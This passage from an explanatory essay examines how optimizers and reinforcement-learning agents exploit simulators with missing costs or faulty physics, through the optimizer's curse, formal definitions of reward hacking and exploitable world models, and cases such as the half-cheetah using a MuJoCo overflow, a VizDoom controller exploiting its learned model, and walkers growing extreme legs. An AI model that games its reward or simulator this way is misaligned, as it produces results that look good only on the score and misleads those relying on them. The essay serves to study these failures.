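He also found that Parkes's charge penalizes short bars, which isn't quite the same as penalizing joints. For the load between two supports, two trusses each needed 4.00 units of bars, one with four joints and one with more. The method charged the four-joint truss 6.83 times the notional length and the other only 5.83 times, so it never chose the truss with the fewest joints, however high the charge. Parkes's charge stops the runaway growth in joints but leaves out part of their cost.

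### Random errors and the optimizer's curse

An optimizer's choice can also look too good when the simulator has no consistent bias. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analyses choices between options whose estimated values contain random errors that average zero. Suppose ten brackets have exactly the same true reward, and the simulator adds an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 euro to each score. Each bracket's score is right on average, but the highest of the ten scores is on average about 1.54 euros too high, because the winner is the bracket with the highest error. With 1,000 brackets, the average excess is about 3.24 euros.

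The effect is smaller when some options are really better than others. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, show that if three options have equal true values, the winner is overestimated by 0.85 standard deviations. If the true values are one standard deviation apart, the overestimate falls to 0.54, and the best option wins 73% of the time. If they are two standard deviations apart, it falls to 0.21, and the best option wins 92% of the time. The original paper gave 0.22 and 0.05 for the last two cases because of a simulation error.

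Unlike random error, a missing cost makes every design look better than it is, so the average score is wrong as well as the winning one. Repeating the simulation doesn't correct this. Averaging 100 simulations of each bracket would cut the random error tenfold, and the winner would look only about 0.15 euros too good, but 100 simulations of the thin-walled vessel would all omit the same 4,000 euros.

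If ten brackets are equally good, choosing the one with the luckiest estimate leads to disappointment but loses the company nothing. But the thin-walled vessel does 4,000 euros worse than forecast, and another design would have avoided 3,610 euros of that loss. Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which pulls each estimate towards what the analyst expected before seeing it. When all the estimates are equally reliable and the prior expectation is the same for every option, the correction moves each estimate the same fraction of the way towards that expectation, so their order doesn't change. It would make the forecast for the thin wall less optimistic, but the thin wall would still rank first.

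The two effects can add up. Suppose ten designs have the same true reward, there is no random error, and their missing costs are normally distributed with a mean of 5 euros and a standard deviation of 1 euro. The optimizer picks the design with the largest missing cost, which averages 6.54 euros. The omission alone accounts for 5 euros, and selection adds 1.54.

### Whether most omissions are harmless

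Engineers build good products with simulators that leave out thousands of things, so one more omission may not matter. The regret bound shows that an omission can make the choice only slightly worse if the missing cost varies by a few euros between designs, and no worse if the cost is the same for every design, like that of the bracket's inspection.

Omitting a cost is also harmless if it rises with a counted one. If the vessel also needs a coating that costs 20t euros, steel and coating together cost 120t, which ranks the designs in the same order as the steel cost of 100t. Omitting a cost is dangerous when it falls as a counted cost rises, as the cost of failures does.

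Limits on the design can protect against even a large missing cost. With a minimum thickness of 1 centimetre, the loss on the vessel is 100 euros. With a minimum of 2 centimetres, the agent finds the true optimum, even though the simulator omits half of that design's cost. But a limit helps this much only if the person setting it already has a rough idea of where the missing cost becomes serious.

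Staying close to current practice also helps. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that small improvements in the proxy are real improvements under two conditions. The proxy must count the attributes that currently yield the most utility per unit of resource, and the robot must not waste resources, so that it gives up uncounted attributes only in exchange for counted ones. When the wall is 5 centimetres thick, thinning it saves steel at a rate of 100 euros per centimetre and adds failure costs at a rate of 16 euros per centimetre, so the factory gains from the first cuts.

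The type of objective also matters. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, an essay responding to Russell's remark, points out that his claim isn't obviously true. It is likely to hold when maximizing pushes the counted variables to unusual values, but it might fail if they only need to reach plausible ones. For example, an agent told to spend about 300 euros on steel would choose a 3-centimetre wall, with a true cost of 433 euros. But the essay also counts minimizing variance as dangerous optimization, as its title indicates, so a modest-sounding target doesn't guarantee safety.

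These conditions explain why an omission can look harmless for years. For thicknesses between 5 and 10 centimetres, the cost of failures varies by only 40 euros, while the cost of steel varies by 500. An engineer whose records cover only vessels in this range would have good reason to leave failures out of the simulator. The engineer would have no data on the thickness at which the cost of failures reaches 4,000 euros, because nobody has built such a vessel.

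So most omissions may well be harmless, but that is little reassurance. When several costs are missing, M is their sum, and the regret bound adds up one difference for each. Even if ninety-nine missing costs are the same for every design and so add nothing to the bound, the hundredth can account for the whole loss.

### What reinforcement learning adds

None of the mathematics so far is specific to reinforcement learning. The regret bound requires only that the chosen design has the highest simulated reward, and Michell derived his frames by hand. Minimizing 100t in a spreadsheet would also produce a wall of 0.1 centimetres. Reinforcement learning changes how likely and how serious such a mistake is.

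One reason is that agents try many designs. If someone draws ten wall thicknesses at random and keeps the thinnest, it will average 1 centimetre, and a vessel with that wall costs 500 euros. The thinnest of 100 draws averages about 0.2 centimetres, which costs about 2,000 euros, and the thinnest of 1,000 averages about 0.11 centimetres, which costs about 3,650 euros. The airfoil agent tried more than 1,000 designs. Agents also concentrate their trials where scores have been high, so they can reach extreme designs in fewer trials than random drawing would need.

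The agent also needs only a score from the simulator. Anyone who writes down the formula 100t can see that it favours ever thinner walls and will ask what is missing, just as Prager could see that Michell's formula left out the cost of joints. Engineers often use reinforcement learning because their simulator is too complicated for that kind of analysis, so the person who receives the recommendation may be the first to see the extreme design.

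In problems with many steps, an agent can profit from the same error repeatedly, whereas in a one-step design problem it can do so only once per episode. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example with an intermediate goal and a final goal. Reaching the final goal earns a large reward but then keeps the agent in an ordinary state for a very long time. If the reward function mistakenly gives a reward for being at the intermediate goal, even one a twentieth the size of the final goal's, the policy with the highest average simulated reward stays at the intermediate goal forever.

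A policy can also repeat its mistake after training. If the factory uses a policy to set the wall thickness for each new order, a failure cost missing from the simulator affects every vessel the factory sells.

However, agents are often poor optimizers. They can settle on a mediocre design or run out of training time, which limits the damage. An agent that stopped at a wall thickness of 1 centimetre would cost the factory 100 euros more than the best vessel, compared with 3,610 euros more at 0.1 centimetres. But developers judge progress by the simulated score, so they have every reason to improve the optimization. Further training that thinned the wall from 1 centimetre to 0.1 would save 90 euros in the simulator while raising the true cost by 3,510.

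## Missing costs in the reward and errors in the simulated world

The identity R_sim(d) = R_true(d) + M(d) assumes that the simulator predicts events correctly and that the only error is leaving out the cost of some of them. A simulator can also predict the wrong events. If a battery never wears out in simulation, the reward function never deducts the cost of a new one, even when it contains the right price. Both errors can make a design's simulated reward too high, but they need different fixes.

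### Two ways to lose the cost of a battery

With fast charging, the delivery drone from the earlier example earns 510 euros a month and its 300-euro battery lasts 10 months. With gentle charging, it earns 500 euros a month and the battery lasts 30 months. Suppose each training episode now runs for 30 months and the drone's monthly earnings stay constant until its battery fails. Fast charging then wears out three batteries per episode, and gentle charging wears out one.

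In one faulty simulator, the battery loses capacity with use and the program replaces it when it fails, but the reward function doesn't subtract the price of the new battery. In another, the reward function subtracts 300 euros for every new battery, but the battery never loses capacity, so it never fails.

| Simulator | Batteries used, fast / gentle | Charge per battery (€) | Score, fast (€) | Score, gentle (€) |
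|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward omits the charge | 3 / 1 | 0 | 15,300 | 15,000 |
| Capacity never declines | 0 / 0 | 300 | 15,300 | 15,000 |
| Complete | 3 / 1 | 300 | 14,400 | 14,700 |

A log of the battery's simulated capacity distinguishes the two faulty simulators, though the scores alone don't. The capacity falls in one simulator and stays flat in the other.

The first simulator needs one extra line in its reward function, while the second needs a model of wear. A programmer could patch the second with a fee of 1 euro for each fast charge and about 33 cents for each gentle one, which at 30 charges a month adds up to the right battery cost. But the agent would still never encounter an old battery, so it couldn't learn to fly shorter routes as the battery ages. Leaving wear out of the reward removes only its price, whereas leaving it out of the transition model removes all its consequences,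 including the risk that a drone runs out of charge in mid-air.

A little algebra separates the two errors. Write J(r, T) for a policy's expected total reward under reward function r and transition model T. If r and T are complete, and r_sim and T_sim are the simulator's versions, then

$$J(r_{sim},T_{sim}) - J(r,T) = \left[J(r_{sim},T_{sim}) - J(r,T_{sim})\right] + \left[J(r,T_{sim}) - J(r,T)\right]$$

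The first bracket is the missing cost as measured in the simulated world, and the second is the error caused by wrong transitions. For fast charging, a reward that omits the charge for new batteries is enough to produce an error of 900 euros in the first bracket, and a simulator in which capacity never declines is enough to produce the same error in the second. If a simulator has both faults, the first bracket is zero, because no simulated battery fails and the charge would never apply. A programmer who then adds the charge will see no change in any score and may wrongly conclude that wear is cheap.

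A missing cost always makes a policy look better than it is, but a transition error can make it look better or worse. For example, a simulator that wore batteries out too quickly could lead the agent to reject a good charging policy.

### Hackable rewards and exploitable transition models

The formal study of such reversals began with rewards. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

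$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Here J₁ and J₂ are a policy's expected total rewards under the two reward functions, with the same transition model for both. In words, one reward function ranks π′ strictly above π, and the other ranks π strictly above π′. This is the earlier condition for a wrong simulated ranking, applied to every pair of policies in a set.

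*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a matching definition for transition models. It keeps the reward function fixed and calls two transition models T and T′ exploitable if the set contains policies with

$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi)$$

If T is the real world and T′ is the simulator, then policy π is better in the real world, but π′ scores higher in simulation. For example, π could be gentle charging and π′ fast charging, if the simulated battery never loses capacity.

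Skalse and colleagues use the example of a cleaning robot to show that some omissions are safe. The owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally, at 1 point each. If the reward covers only the attic and the bedroom, the robot never prefers a worse set of clean rooms to a better one, because cleaning one more rewarded room is worth at least as much as cleaning the kitchen. If the reward covers only the attic, the robot prefers cleaning the attic (1 true point) to cleaning the other two rooms (2 true points). Their rule of thumb is that an omission does no harm if everything left out matters less in total than any single thing the reward includes.

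They concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a pair of rewards as hackable even if the only reversal involves a policy that training would never reach. Their example is that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a less strict definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which uses a reference policy, a trusted way of acting such as current practice. The simulated reward must first correlate with the true reward under that policy. It is then hackable if

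$$J_{true}(\pi^*_{sim}) < J_{true}(\pi_{ref})$$

where π*_sim is the best policy under the simulated reward. If the company already charges its drones gently, a switch to fast charging meets this condition, because 14,400 is less than 14,700. If its current practice truly earns 14,000 euros, the switch doesn't meet it, although the agent still missed a better policy.

### Reversals on large sets of policies

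Leaving the kitchen out of the cleaning robot's reward is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. Suppose the robot always cleans the kitchen and tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic. Its average reward is 0.5 when only the attic and bedroom count, but its true average is 1.5. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 on both measures, so the incomplete reward ranks the attic-only policy higher even though its true reward is lower.

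*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that something similar happens for almost any imperfect transition model. The proof covers sets of policies that contain an open subset, which roughly means that the set includes a policy whose action probabilities can all be changed slightly in any direction without leaving the set. On such a set, two transition models are exploitable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

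The proof compares the gradients of a policy's value under the two models. If the gradients point in different directions, some small change to the policy raises its value under one model and lowers it under the other. Making that change and making its reverse give two policies that rank in opposite orders under the two models.

In the remaining case, the two directions agree throughout the open subset. A policy's value is a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities, so agreement in one region extends to all policies. The two models then rank all policies in the same order.

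An invented example shows how a small simulator error can make a change in policy look profitable when it reduces true profit. Suppose that using fast charging at busy times adds 6 euros to the drone's true monthly profit, and using it at quiet times adds 1 euro. A slightly wrong simulator predicts 8 euros and 2 euros. A policy can fast-charge with any probability at either time, and the gains scale with the probabilities. Lowering the busy-time probability by 0.1 and raising the quiet-time probability by 0.5 increases the simulated profit by 20 cents (−0.8 + 1.0) but reduces the true profit by 10 cents (−0.6 + 0.5). This reversal occurs even though the simulator correctly predicts that fast charging increases profit at both times, and by more at busy times.

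The theorem also covers the set of all policies whose value is within a fixed distance of the best, so restricting attention to good policies doesn't avoid its conclusion. It covers the set of all nearly deterministic policies too. It also applies to rewards, which makes the earlier theorem of Skalse and colleagues a special case.

But the theorem proves only that some pair of policies is ranked wrongly. It doesn't estimate the resulting loss, which could be 10 cents or 10,000 euros. It also doesn't show that the policy that scores highest in the simulator is a bad one. In the example, fast charging at all times scores highest both in the simulator and in the real world.

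### Rewriting one fault as the other

The two definitions have the same form, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that the two faults are not equivalent, because the translation between them works in only one direction.

Its Proposition 3 states that every case of exploitation can be rewritten as a case of hacking. If a simulator wrongly ranks policy A above policy B because of its transition model, the rewritten case uses the real transition model with a new reward. For each state and action, the new reward is how often A takes that action in that state minus how often B does. This reward ranks A above B by construction, so its ranking of the pair differs from the original reward's.

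Suppose one drone policy makes 30 fast charges in a month and the other makes 30 gentle ones. The new reward is then +30 for each fast charge and −30 for each gentle charge. The fast policy scores 30 × 30 = 900 and the gentle policy scores −900, whatever happens to the battery. The gentle policy still ranks first under the original reward in the real world.

The new, artificial reward reproduces the faulty simulator's wrong ranking of one pair of policies, but it needn't match the simulator's ranking of any other pair. The proposition therefore doesn't show that engineers can repair a bad wear model by editing the reward.

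Counterexample 1 shows that the converse fails. It has two possible actions and two reward functions. One function gives a reward of 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, and the other does the opposite. One policy always takes the first action, and another always takes the second. The reward functions rank these policies in opposite orders, so the pair of reward functions is hackable. But neither policy's total reward depends on which states it visits, so no change to the transition model could alter either ranking.

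Some missing costs depend only on the agent's decision. For example, the reward may omit a fee the company pays for each night flight. This omission cannot be represented as an error in simulating what happens after take-off, and improving the simulated physics will not reveal it.

In a one-step problem such as the bracket, the formal difference between a missing cost and an error in the simulated world disappears. The reward depends directly on the chosen design and not on any later state, so there are no transitions to get wrong. A faulty stress calculation and a missing milling cost both distort the same reward. Engineers should still distinguish them, because a test of the bracket's strength can expose the faulty calculation but not the missing cost.

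### Finite sets of policies

Reversals are avoidable when the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies. In the example of busy and quiet times, suppose the list has just four policies, which either always or never use fast charging at busy times and either always or never use it at quiet times. Their extra profits are 0, 2, 8 and 10 euros in the simulator and 0, 1, 6 and 7 euros in reality, so the policies rank in the same order in both.

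Skalse and colleagues prove that for any true reward and finite set of policies, there is another reward that ranks the policies differently without reversing any pair or giving them all the same value. Their proof gradually changes the true reward until two policies are about to swap places. At that point the two must tie, and the reward there has the required property.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a missing condition to the original statement. The policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state) must not all lie on a single line. If they do, every reward ranks the policies in one fixed order, in the reverse order, or as all equal.

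The guarantee is only that some safe but imperfect reward exists. A reward that mistakenly omits a milling cost may or may not be safe.

Transition models have no such guarantee, even under the same conditions. Counterexample 2 proves this with three policies in a world of two states, where each state has one right action worth 1 point. The first policy always takes the right action, the second never does, and the third takes the same action in both states, so it is right in only one. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first is worth 10, the second 0, and the third between 0.5 and 9.5, depending on how the world moves between states. Every transition model therefore ranks the policies in the same order, and no model can differ from the true one while remaining safe.

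This failure is harmless because no transition error can cause a reversal in that world. The counterexample shows that a safe but imperfect model doesn't always exist, but it doesn't show that finite sets are dangerous. Whether simple conditions could guarantee safe transition models on finite sets is an open question.

### How large a reversal can be

To exclude trivial cases, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also defines a graded version. Two transition models are ε-exploitable if they disagree about some pair of policies by more than ε each:

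$$J_T(\pi) - J_T(\pi') > \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad J_{T'}(\pi') - J_{T'}(\pi) > \varepsilon$$

Whether this can happen depends on how wrong the model is and how far ahead the agent plans. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of possible next states after a single action. The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, so a discount of 0.99 corresponds to 100 steps. The models can't be ε-exploitable if the effective horizon is at most

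$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

The proof starts from a known bound on how far a policy's values under the two models can differ. For an effective horizon h, that difference is at most

$$B = h - \frac{h}{1+(h-1)\delta}$$

If the models disagreed by more than ε in both directions, the value errors for the two policies would add up to more than 2ε, so at least one would exceed ε. This is impossible when B ≤ ε. Solving B = ε for h gives the formula for H.

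Suppose each step is one battery charge, and a simulator omits a battery failure that really follows 1 charge in 100, so δ is 0.01. For ε = 1, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Extending it to 101 steps, roughly ten times as far, requires an error a hundred times smaller, or 1 in 10,000. If the engineers instead leave the error at 0.01 and plan 100 steps ahead, the bound allows a disagreement of nearly 50 in either direction, out of a possible total of 100, even though the omission hardly affects any single prediction.

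The tolerance ε limits only the smaller of the two disagreements, not the true loss. A policy could look only slightly better in simulation and be much worse in reality. The same bound on values limits the loss to at most 2B, which is 2 points in the 11-step case.

Actual reversals can be much smaller than the bound. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives two examples of exploitable pairs of models, each with three states and a discount of 0.9, and compares policies that use the same action probability in every state. In the first pair, δ is 0.81, the bound is 8.79, and the largest actual reversal is 0.66. In the second, δ is 0.64 and the largest reversal is 4.35. The second pair has the smaller prediction error but the larger reversal, so δ alone is a poor predictor of the reversal's size.

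Computing δ requires the real transition probabilities, which the engineers often don't know. The theorems also assume finitely many states and actions, so they don't strictly cover a bracket whose thickness can take any value. None of them describes training. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking", since an agent may never come across the policies that the rewards rank differently.

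### Two agents that gained from faulty worlds

Two older experiments show agents finding such policies. *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Rajan and colleagues, 2021) describes the first. Its agent controlled the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner simulated in MuJoCo, a widely used physics engine, and earned reward for forward speed. The algorithm learned to predict the runner's movements and used those predictions to plan its actions. A program tuned the algorithm's many settings, and the resulting agent far outperformed versions that a human expert had set up.

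The agent became so fast that, in the researchers' words, it "breaks down" the simulator. Their plot marks where evaluation hit a MuJoCo bug that caused numerical overflow, the same kind of failure that hid the braking forces in Feldt's aircraft simulator. The markers show when the overflow began but not how much of the score depended on it. Skalse and colleagues describe the agent's gait as a novel cartwheel and cite the case as evidence that better optimization can change behaviour suddenly.

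The half-cheetah example involves both kinds of fault. The overflow is an error in the simulated physics, but the cartwheel also depends on a reward that counts forward speed and has no term for staying upright. Nathan Lambert, a co-author of the experiment, discusses it in Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation*, where he notes that metrics outside the reward "have a weight of 0".

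The second experiment is a purer case of a transition error. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained neural networks on recordings of a VizDoom game in which monsters throw fireballs from across a room. The networks learned to predict the next image in compressed form and whether the player would die. Such a learned simulator is called a world model. A small controller then trained entirely inside it, earning one point for each time step it survived, up to 2,100.

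In some runs, the controller moved in ways that stopped the simulated monsters from firing. When the randomness of the world model's predictions was set very low, the controller's policy scored perfectly inside the model but worse than random play in the real game. Dharna and colleagues add that the agent learned to extinguish incoming fireballs, which the real game doesn't allow. They explain that such a policy usually succeeds by visiting states unlike those in the training data, where the model's predictions are wrong.

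The fault was in the simulated world, not the reward. The reward measured survival, which was what the researchers wanted, and a fatal hit would have ended the run. But fatal hits had almost stopped happening in the simulation, just as batteries never fail in a simulator that keeps their capacity constant, so an extra penalty for being hit would not have helped.

*Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), a later version of the work, reports that making the simulated game more random helped prevent the controller from exploiting the model's imperfections. The noisier game was harder than the real one, and agents that survived in it could do well in the real game, even though the world model couldn't keep track of the number of monsters. Later methods instead penalize an agent for entering states where the model is uncertain.

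Both agents are simple by current standards. They show how exploitation works, but not how often today's agents would do the same.

### When the simulator is itself the goal

Exploiting a simulator is a problem only when the simulator stands in for something else. Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026), in *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators*, separate two aims that researchers often confuse. One is to solve the simulator itself, as in finding the strongest Go player or a faster method of matrix multiplication. The other is to use the simulator as a proxy for deployment, where an agent has to learn while it acts in the real world. *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL* (2025) also warns that confusing a simulator's roles can harm practical projects.

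Whether a behaviour is acceptable or misleading can depend on the researcher's aim. A system called Go-Explore reached high scores in Atari games partly by resetting the game to chosen states, which some researchers called cheating. Vandergrift and colleagues reply that resetting is legitimate if the aim is to solve the game. By the same reasoning, the half-cheetah's score is a success if the aim is to get the highest possible score in MuJoCo, but because it relies on overflow, it is of little use to someone who hopes to learn about running robots.

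They also define simulators as free of consequences, so an agent's mistakes during training damage nothing, whatever the simulator's design. In their example, an agent learns to dose chemicals while it runs a water treatment plant, and its exploratory actions could damage the plant. Most research papers report the score of a policy tested separately, often with exploration switched off, which leaves out the cost of mistakes made while learning.

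Vandergrift and colleagues set aside a third use, sim2real, in which an agent trains in a detailed simulator and engineers then deploy its policy on the real task. A design that an agent recommends and a company builds is closest to this third use. But engineers can easily move into it without noticing. In Vandergrift and colleagues' own example of solving a simulator, an engineer looks for the best controller for a wastewater plant in order to assess the plant's design before building it. The search takes place inside the program, and an optimal controller for the simulated plant solves the problem as posed. Once the engineer uses the controller's score to decide whether to build, the score becomes a forecast of what the real plant will cost to run, and leaving out maintenance costs can change the decision.

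## Designs that looked cheap because manufacture and wear were free

Making a lens accurately costs money, and using a battery wears it out. An optimizer that doesn't account for these costs can produce designs that look better than they are, and researchers have measured the difference for lenses and batteries. Evolutionary search produced the lenses described here, and conventional mathematical optimization planned the use of a large grid battery. The reinforcement-learning examples are a walker that changes its own legs, controllers for smaller batteries, and a carbon-capture plant.

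### Lenses of unlimited size

A camera lens is usually a stack of simpler lenses, because a single piece of glass can't bring all the light from a scene into focus. Designers have no formula for the best stack. According to the textbook chapter *Lens optimization*, they trace rays of light through a candidate design and compute one number for how badly the rays miss their targets. A program then adjusts the curves, thicknesses and gaps to lower that number. According to the chapter, a program that minimizes only blur might return a lens three metres long, so designers add penalties for length and other practical matters.

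In 1990, the International Lens Design Conference set its participants a problem without such a penalty. They had to design a stack of four ordinary glass lenses with a focal length of 100 millimetres. Each lens had to be at least 2 millimetres thick, but the rules set "no upper limit on the size of the lens". Entries were scored on blur, measured as the spread of the points where rays from one distant source land, and averaged over three angles: straight ahead, 10.5 degrees to the side, and 15 degrees. The 11 best entries fell into two families, and the organizers concluded that these were probably the best solutions possible.

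Twelve years later, Beaulieu, Gagné and Parizeau, in *Lens System Design and Re-Engineering with Evolutionary Algorithms*, tried evolutionary search on the same problem. Their program varied 15 numbers, including the curvature of the surfaces, the thickness of the lenses and the gaps between them. If the image was distorted by no more than 1%, a design's fitness was

$$F = \frac{1}{1 + \text{blur}}$$

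and greater distortion reduced it. Length, weight and price don't appear in this formula, so all three were free.

The best evolved design had a blur of 0.0019 millimetres, against 0.0024 for the best human entry. A further evolutionary run made small changes to the evolved design and reduced its blur to 0.0016. The researchers measured both designs with a commercial optics program so that their own software wouldn't favour the evolved ones. They caution that such small values are sensitive to rounding. The size of each design is the sum of the thicknesses and gaps they list for it.

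| | Best human entry | Best evolved design |
|---|---|---|
| Blur (mm) | 0.0024 | 0.0019 |
| Thickest single lens (mm) | 218 | 174 |
| Length from the first surface to the image (mm) | 345 | 592 |

The evolved design is 72% longer, so a camera built around it would be bulkier. The human experts also took advantage of rules that made glass free. Their best entry contains a lens more than twice as thick as the focal length and leaves only a tenth of a millimetre between the last lens and the image.

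In this experiment, the search could not make any lens thicker than 250 millimetres. Beaulieu and colleagues chose that limit to be wide enough for every physically feasible solution, but it also excluded absurd ones, such as a design from later work by the same group. Lehman and colleagues report that this design, by Gagné and others, beat the two human families by a factor of two and met every formal specification, but one of its lenses was over 20 metres thick, or 200 times the focal length. Like the minimum wall thickness of the steel vessel, the limit ruled out designs that the missing cost would have penalised. Beaulieu and colleagues had already proposed adding the cost of lenses in future, perhaps by using a database of commercial lenses with their prices.

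The competition's score also left out most of the image, because it measured blur at only three angles. In *Evolutionary Algorithms Applied to Lens Design*, Thibault, Gagné and colleagues later compared human and evolved designs for the 1990 problem across the whole field of view. The human design's blur was more even. The evolved designs also had more field curvature, a defect in which the sharp image lies on a curved surface instead of the flat sensor. The comparison doesn't prove that the search reduced blur at the three measured angles by increasing it between them, but the score wouldn't have penalized this.

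### An imaging lens that was better only on paper

A design that looks reasonable and meets a realistic specification is more worrying than a 20-metre lens, which is obviously impractical. Thibault and colleagues tested such a case around 2005, again using evolutionary search, this time to design a lens for a near-infrared digital sensor. The specification was much stricter than the competition's. The lens had to be less than 44 millimetres long up to the detector, with each element under 30 millimetres across, and at least 75% of the light from a point had to land within a circle 15 micrometres wide.

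A professional designer spent the client's budget of about 40 hours on a five-lens stack that only just met the specification. The evolved stack also had five lenses, and its blur spot was just over half the size. However, its shapes were less regular, its last two lenses were quite thick, and it bent light more sharply.

Both results describe the nominal design, in which every surface and gap has exactly its intended value. No workshop achieves that. Glass varies slightly from batch to batch, lenses come out a little too thick or thin, and they sit slightly off-centre in the barrel. A tolerance analysis estimates how the lens will perform with such errors. Thibault and colleagues carried it out as follows:

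1. They set a limit for each kind of error. Lens thicknesses, air gaps and centring could each be off by up to 0.1 millimetres, and there were similar limits for the glass and the shape of the surfaces.
2. They allowed one correction after assembly, which was to move the lens relative to the sensor within a range of 5 millimetres to restore focus.
3. They applied the errors one at a time, recorded how much each one enlarged the blur spot, and noted the worst.
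4. They simulated 20 complete lenses of each design, with random errors of every kind at once.

| | Human design | Evolved design |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in blur from the worst single error | 109% | 1,500% |
| Average increase with all errors together | 300% | 850% |
| Smallest and largest increase in 20 trials | 158% to 500% | 225% to 1,900% |
| Spot size that 10% of lenses stay under (µm) | 13 | 15 |
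| Spot size that 50% stay under (µm) | 25 | 34 |
| Spot size that 90% stay under (µm) | 32 | 63 |

The human design was most sensitive to errors in the centring of its third lens. The evolved design was most sensitive to errors in the thickness of its second lens, where a single error could make the blur 16 times as large. Its blur increased by less than this on average, presumably because most of the random errors were well below their limits.

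The earlier condition for a wrong ranking also applies to blur. Let the nominal blur be 1 for the human design and 0.5 for the evolved one. The missing costs are the average increases in blur, which are 300% for the human design, adding 3, and 850% for the evolved design, adding 4.25. The difference of 1.25 exceeds the evolved design's nominal advantage of 0.5, so the ranking reverses, with an average blur of 4.75 for the evolved lens and 4 for the human one. The gap is wider among the worst lenses. In production, 90% of lenses would have a spot size of at most 32 micrometres with the human design and at most 63 with the evolved one.

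The exact two-to-one ratio in that last comparison is uncertain because it comes from only 20 trials. The 90% limit depends on the two or three worst lenses of each design, and there is a 12% chance (0.9 to the power of 20) that 20 random lenses include none from the worst tenth. The human design's advantage looks more certain than its size, because that design also did much better in the single-error test, which doesn't depend on random draws. But the study compares only one human lens with one evolved lens, and the manufacturing errors are simulated.

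Thibault and colleagues weren't surprised by the result. Their search didn't measure robustness, while an experienced designer discards fragile shapes along the way, partly by intuition that is hard to quantify. The human design therefore reflected both a score and knowledge that the score left out. They suggest adding manufacturing and assembly tolerances to the search as another objective, which evolutionary algorithms can handle.

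A company could also prevent the evolved lens's blur by manufacturing it more precisely, but the lens would then be more expensive. *Lens optimization* states that two lenses with nearly identical nominal performance can differ tenfold in price because one tolerates errors and the other doesn't. It also says that tolerances often determine the cost of a lens far more than the nominal design does.

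Lehman and colleagues put the thick lens in a group of cases where the fitness function left out knowledge that experts take for granted. In another case, physicists supplied a well-tested model of the forces between carbon atoms, and William Punch used evolutionary search to look for low-energy arrangements. The search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists patched the model, but the search then broke another physical law, and they ended the collaboration. The error was in the simulated physics, so the arrangement was physically impossible, unlike the fragile lens.

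### Bodies that cost nothing to build

In 1994, Karl Sims used evolutionary search to design simulated creatures made of connected blocks, together with the networks that controlled them. According to Lehman and colleagues, a creature's fitness on land was its average speed over ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for limbs or snake-like movement, but the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, and some added a somersault to travel farther. A tall body starts the test with stored energy, and the score included no penalty for building one.

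Sims fixed this by giving each creature time to fall before measuring its speed. This made a long fall worthless, so he didn't need to penalize height. Peter Krcah was less successful when he tried to evolve creatures that jump. He first scored creatures by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some scored well by being tall towers that never moved. He then measured how far the block that started lowest rose from the ground. Some very tall creatures now seemed to jump nearly ten times as high, but they were toppling head first and swinging their feet into the air. Neither score penalized a tall body, so the search could exploit height under both.

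David Ha gave a reinforcement-learning agent similar freedom in *Reinforcement Learning for Improving Agent Design* (2018). The agent controlled a simulated two-legged walker, and training adjusted both the policy and the dimensions of the legs using the same reward. *Specification Gaming Examples* reports that the agent developed extremely long legs that let it fall forward and reach the goal. Sims's creatures used much the same trick, which supports the earlier argument that different kinds of search can find the same exploit.

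Ha also ran versions that rewarded smaller legs, which in effect penalized the use of material. The walker's simulator, however, treats its parts as rigid bodies, which have weight but can't bend or snap, so a thin leg presumably saved material without any risk of breaking. This is an inference from the type of simulator, not one of Ha's findings. A real leg would have to be strong enough for the job, so a designer who wanted to build the walker would have to add a stress calculation like the one for the drone's bracket.

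### What a grid battery earns when wear is free

Unlike manufacturing costs, which arise before a design is used, the cost of wear builds up gradually during use. Each time a battery charges and discharges, its owner can earn money, but the battery loses a little capacity. *Robust and learning-augmented algorithms for degradation-aware battery optimization* (2026) describes this wear as an opportunity cost, meaning future revenue lost because of today's use. This cost is easy to leave out because the owner doesn't pay it at the time, and hard to calculate because it depends on future electricity prices and how the battery will age.

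Xia, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *Lifetime Profit-Maximising Co-optimisation of Multi-Service Stacking for Battery Storage*, measured the effect of ignoring battery wear when planning how to use a battery. Their simulated battery serves the electricity grid of Great Britain. It can buy electricity when it is cheap and sell it when it is expensive. The grid operator also pays for the battery to be ready to absorb or release power when the grid's frequency drifts away from 50 hertz. A planning program used standard mathematical optimization, not reinforcement learning, to choose between these services with market data from 2024, and it updated its plan as time went on.

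The study could make this comparison because it used two models of the battery. The planner made decisions using a simple model, and a more detailed simulator called SimSES then carried them out and computed the resulting wear. One version of the planner ignored wear, although SimSES still aged the battery. The other versions either limited daily use or counted wear as a cost, using formulas of varying accuracy. Some formulas included only cycle ageing, which comes from use, while others added calendar ageing, which happens even when the battery is idle. Each simulation ended after 20 years, or earlier if the battery lost 20% of its original capacity.

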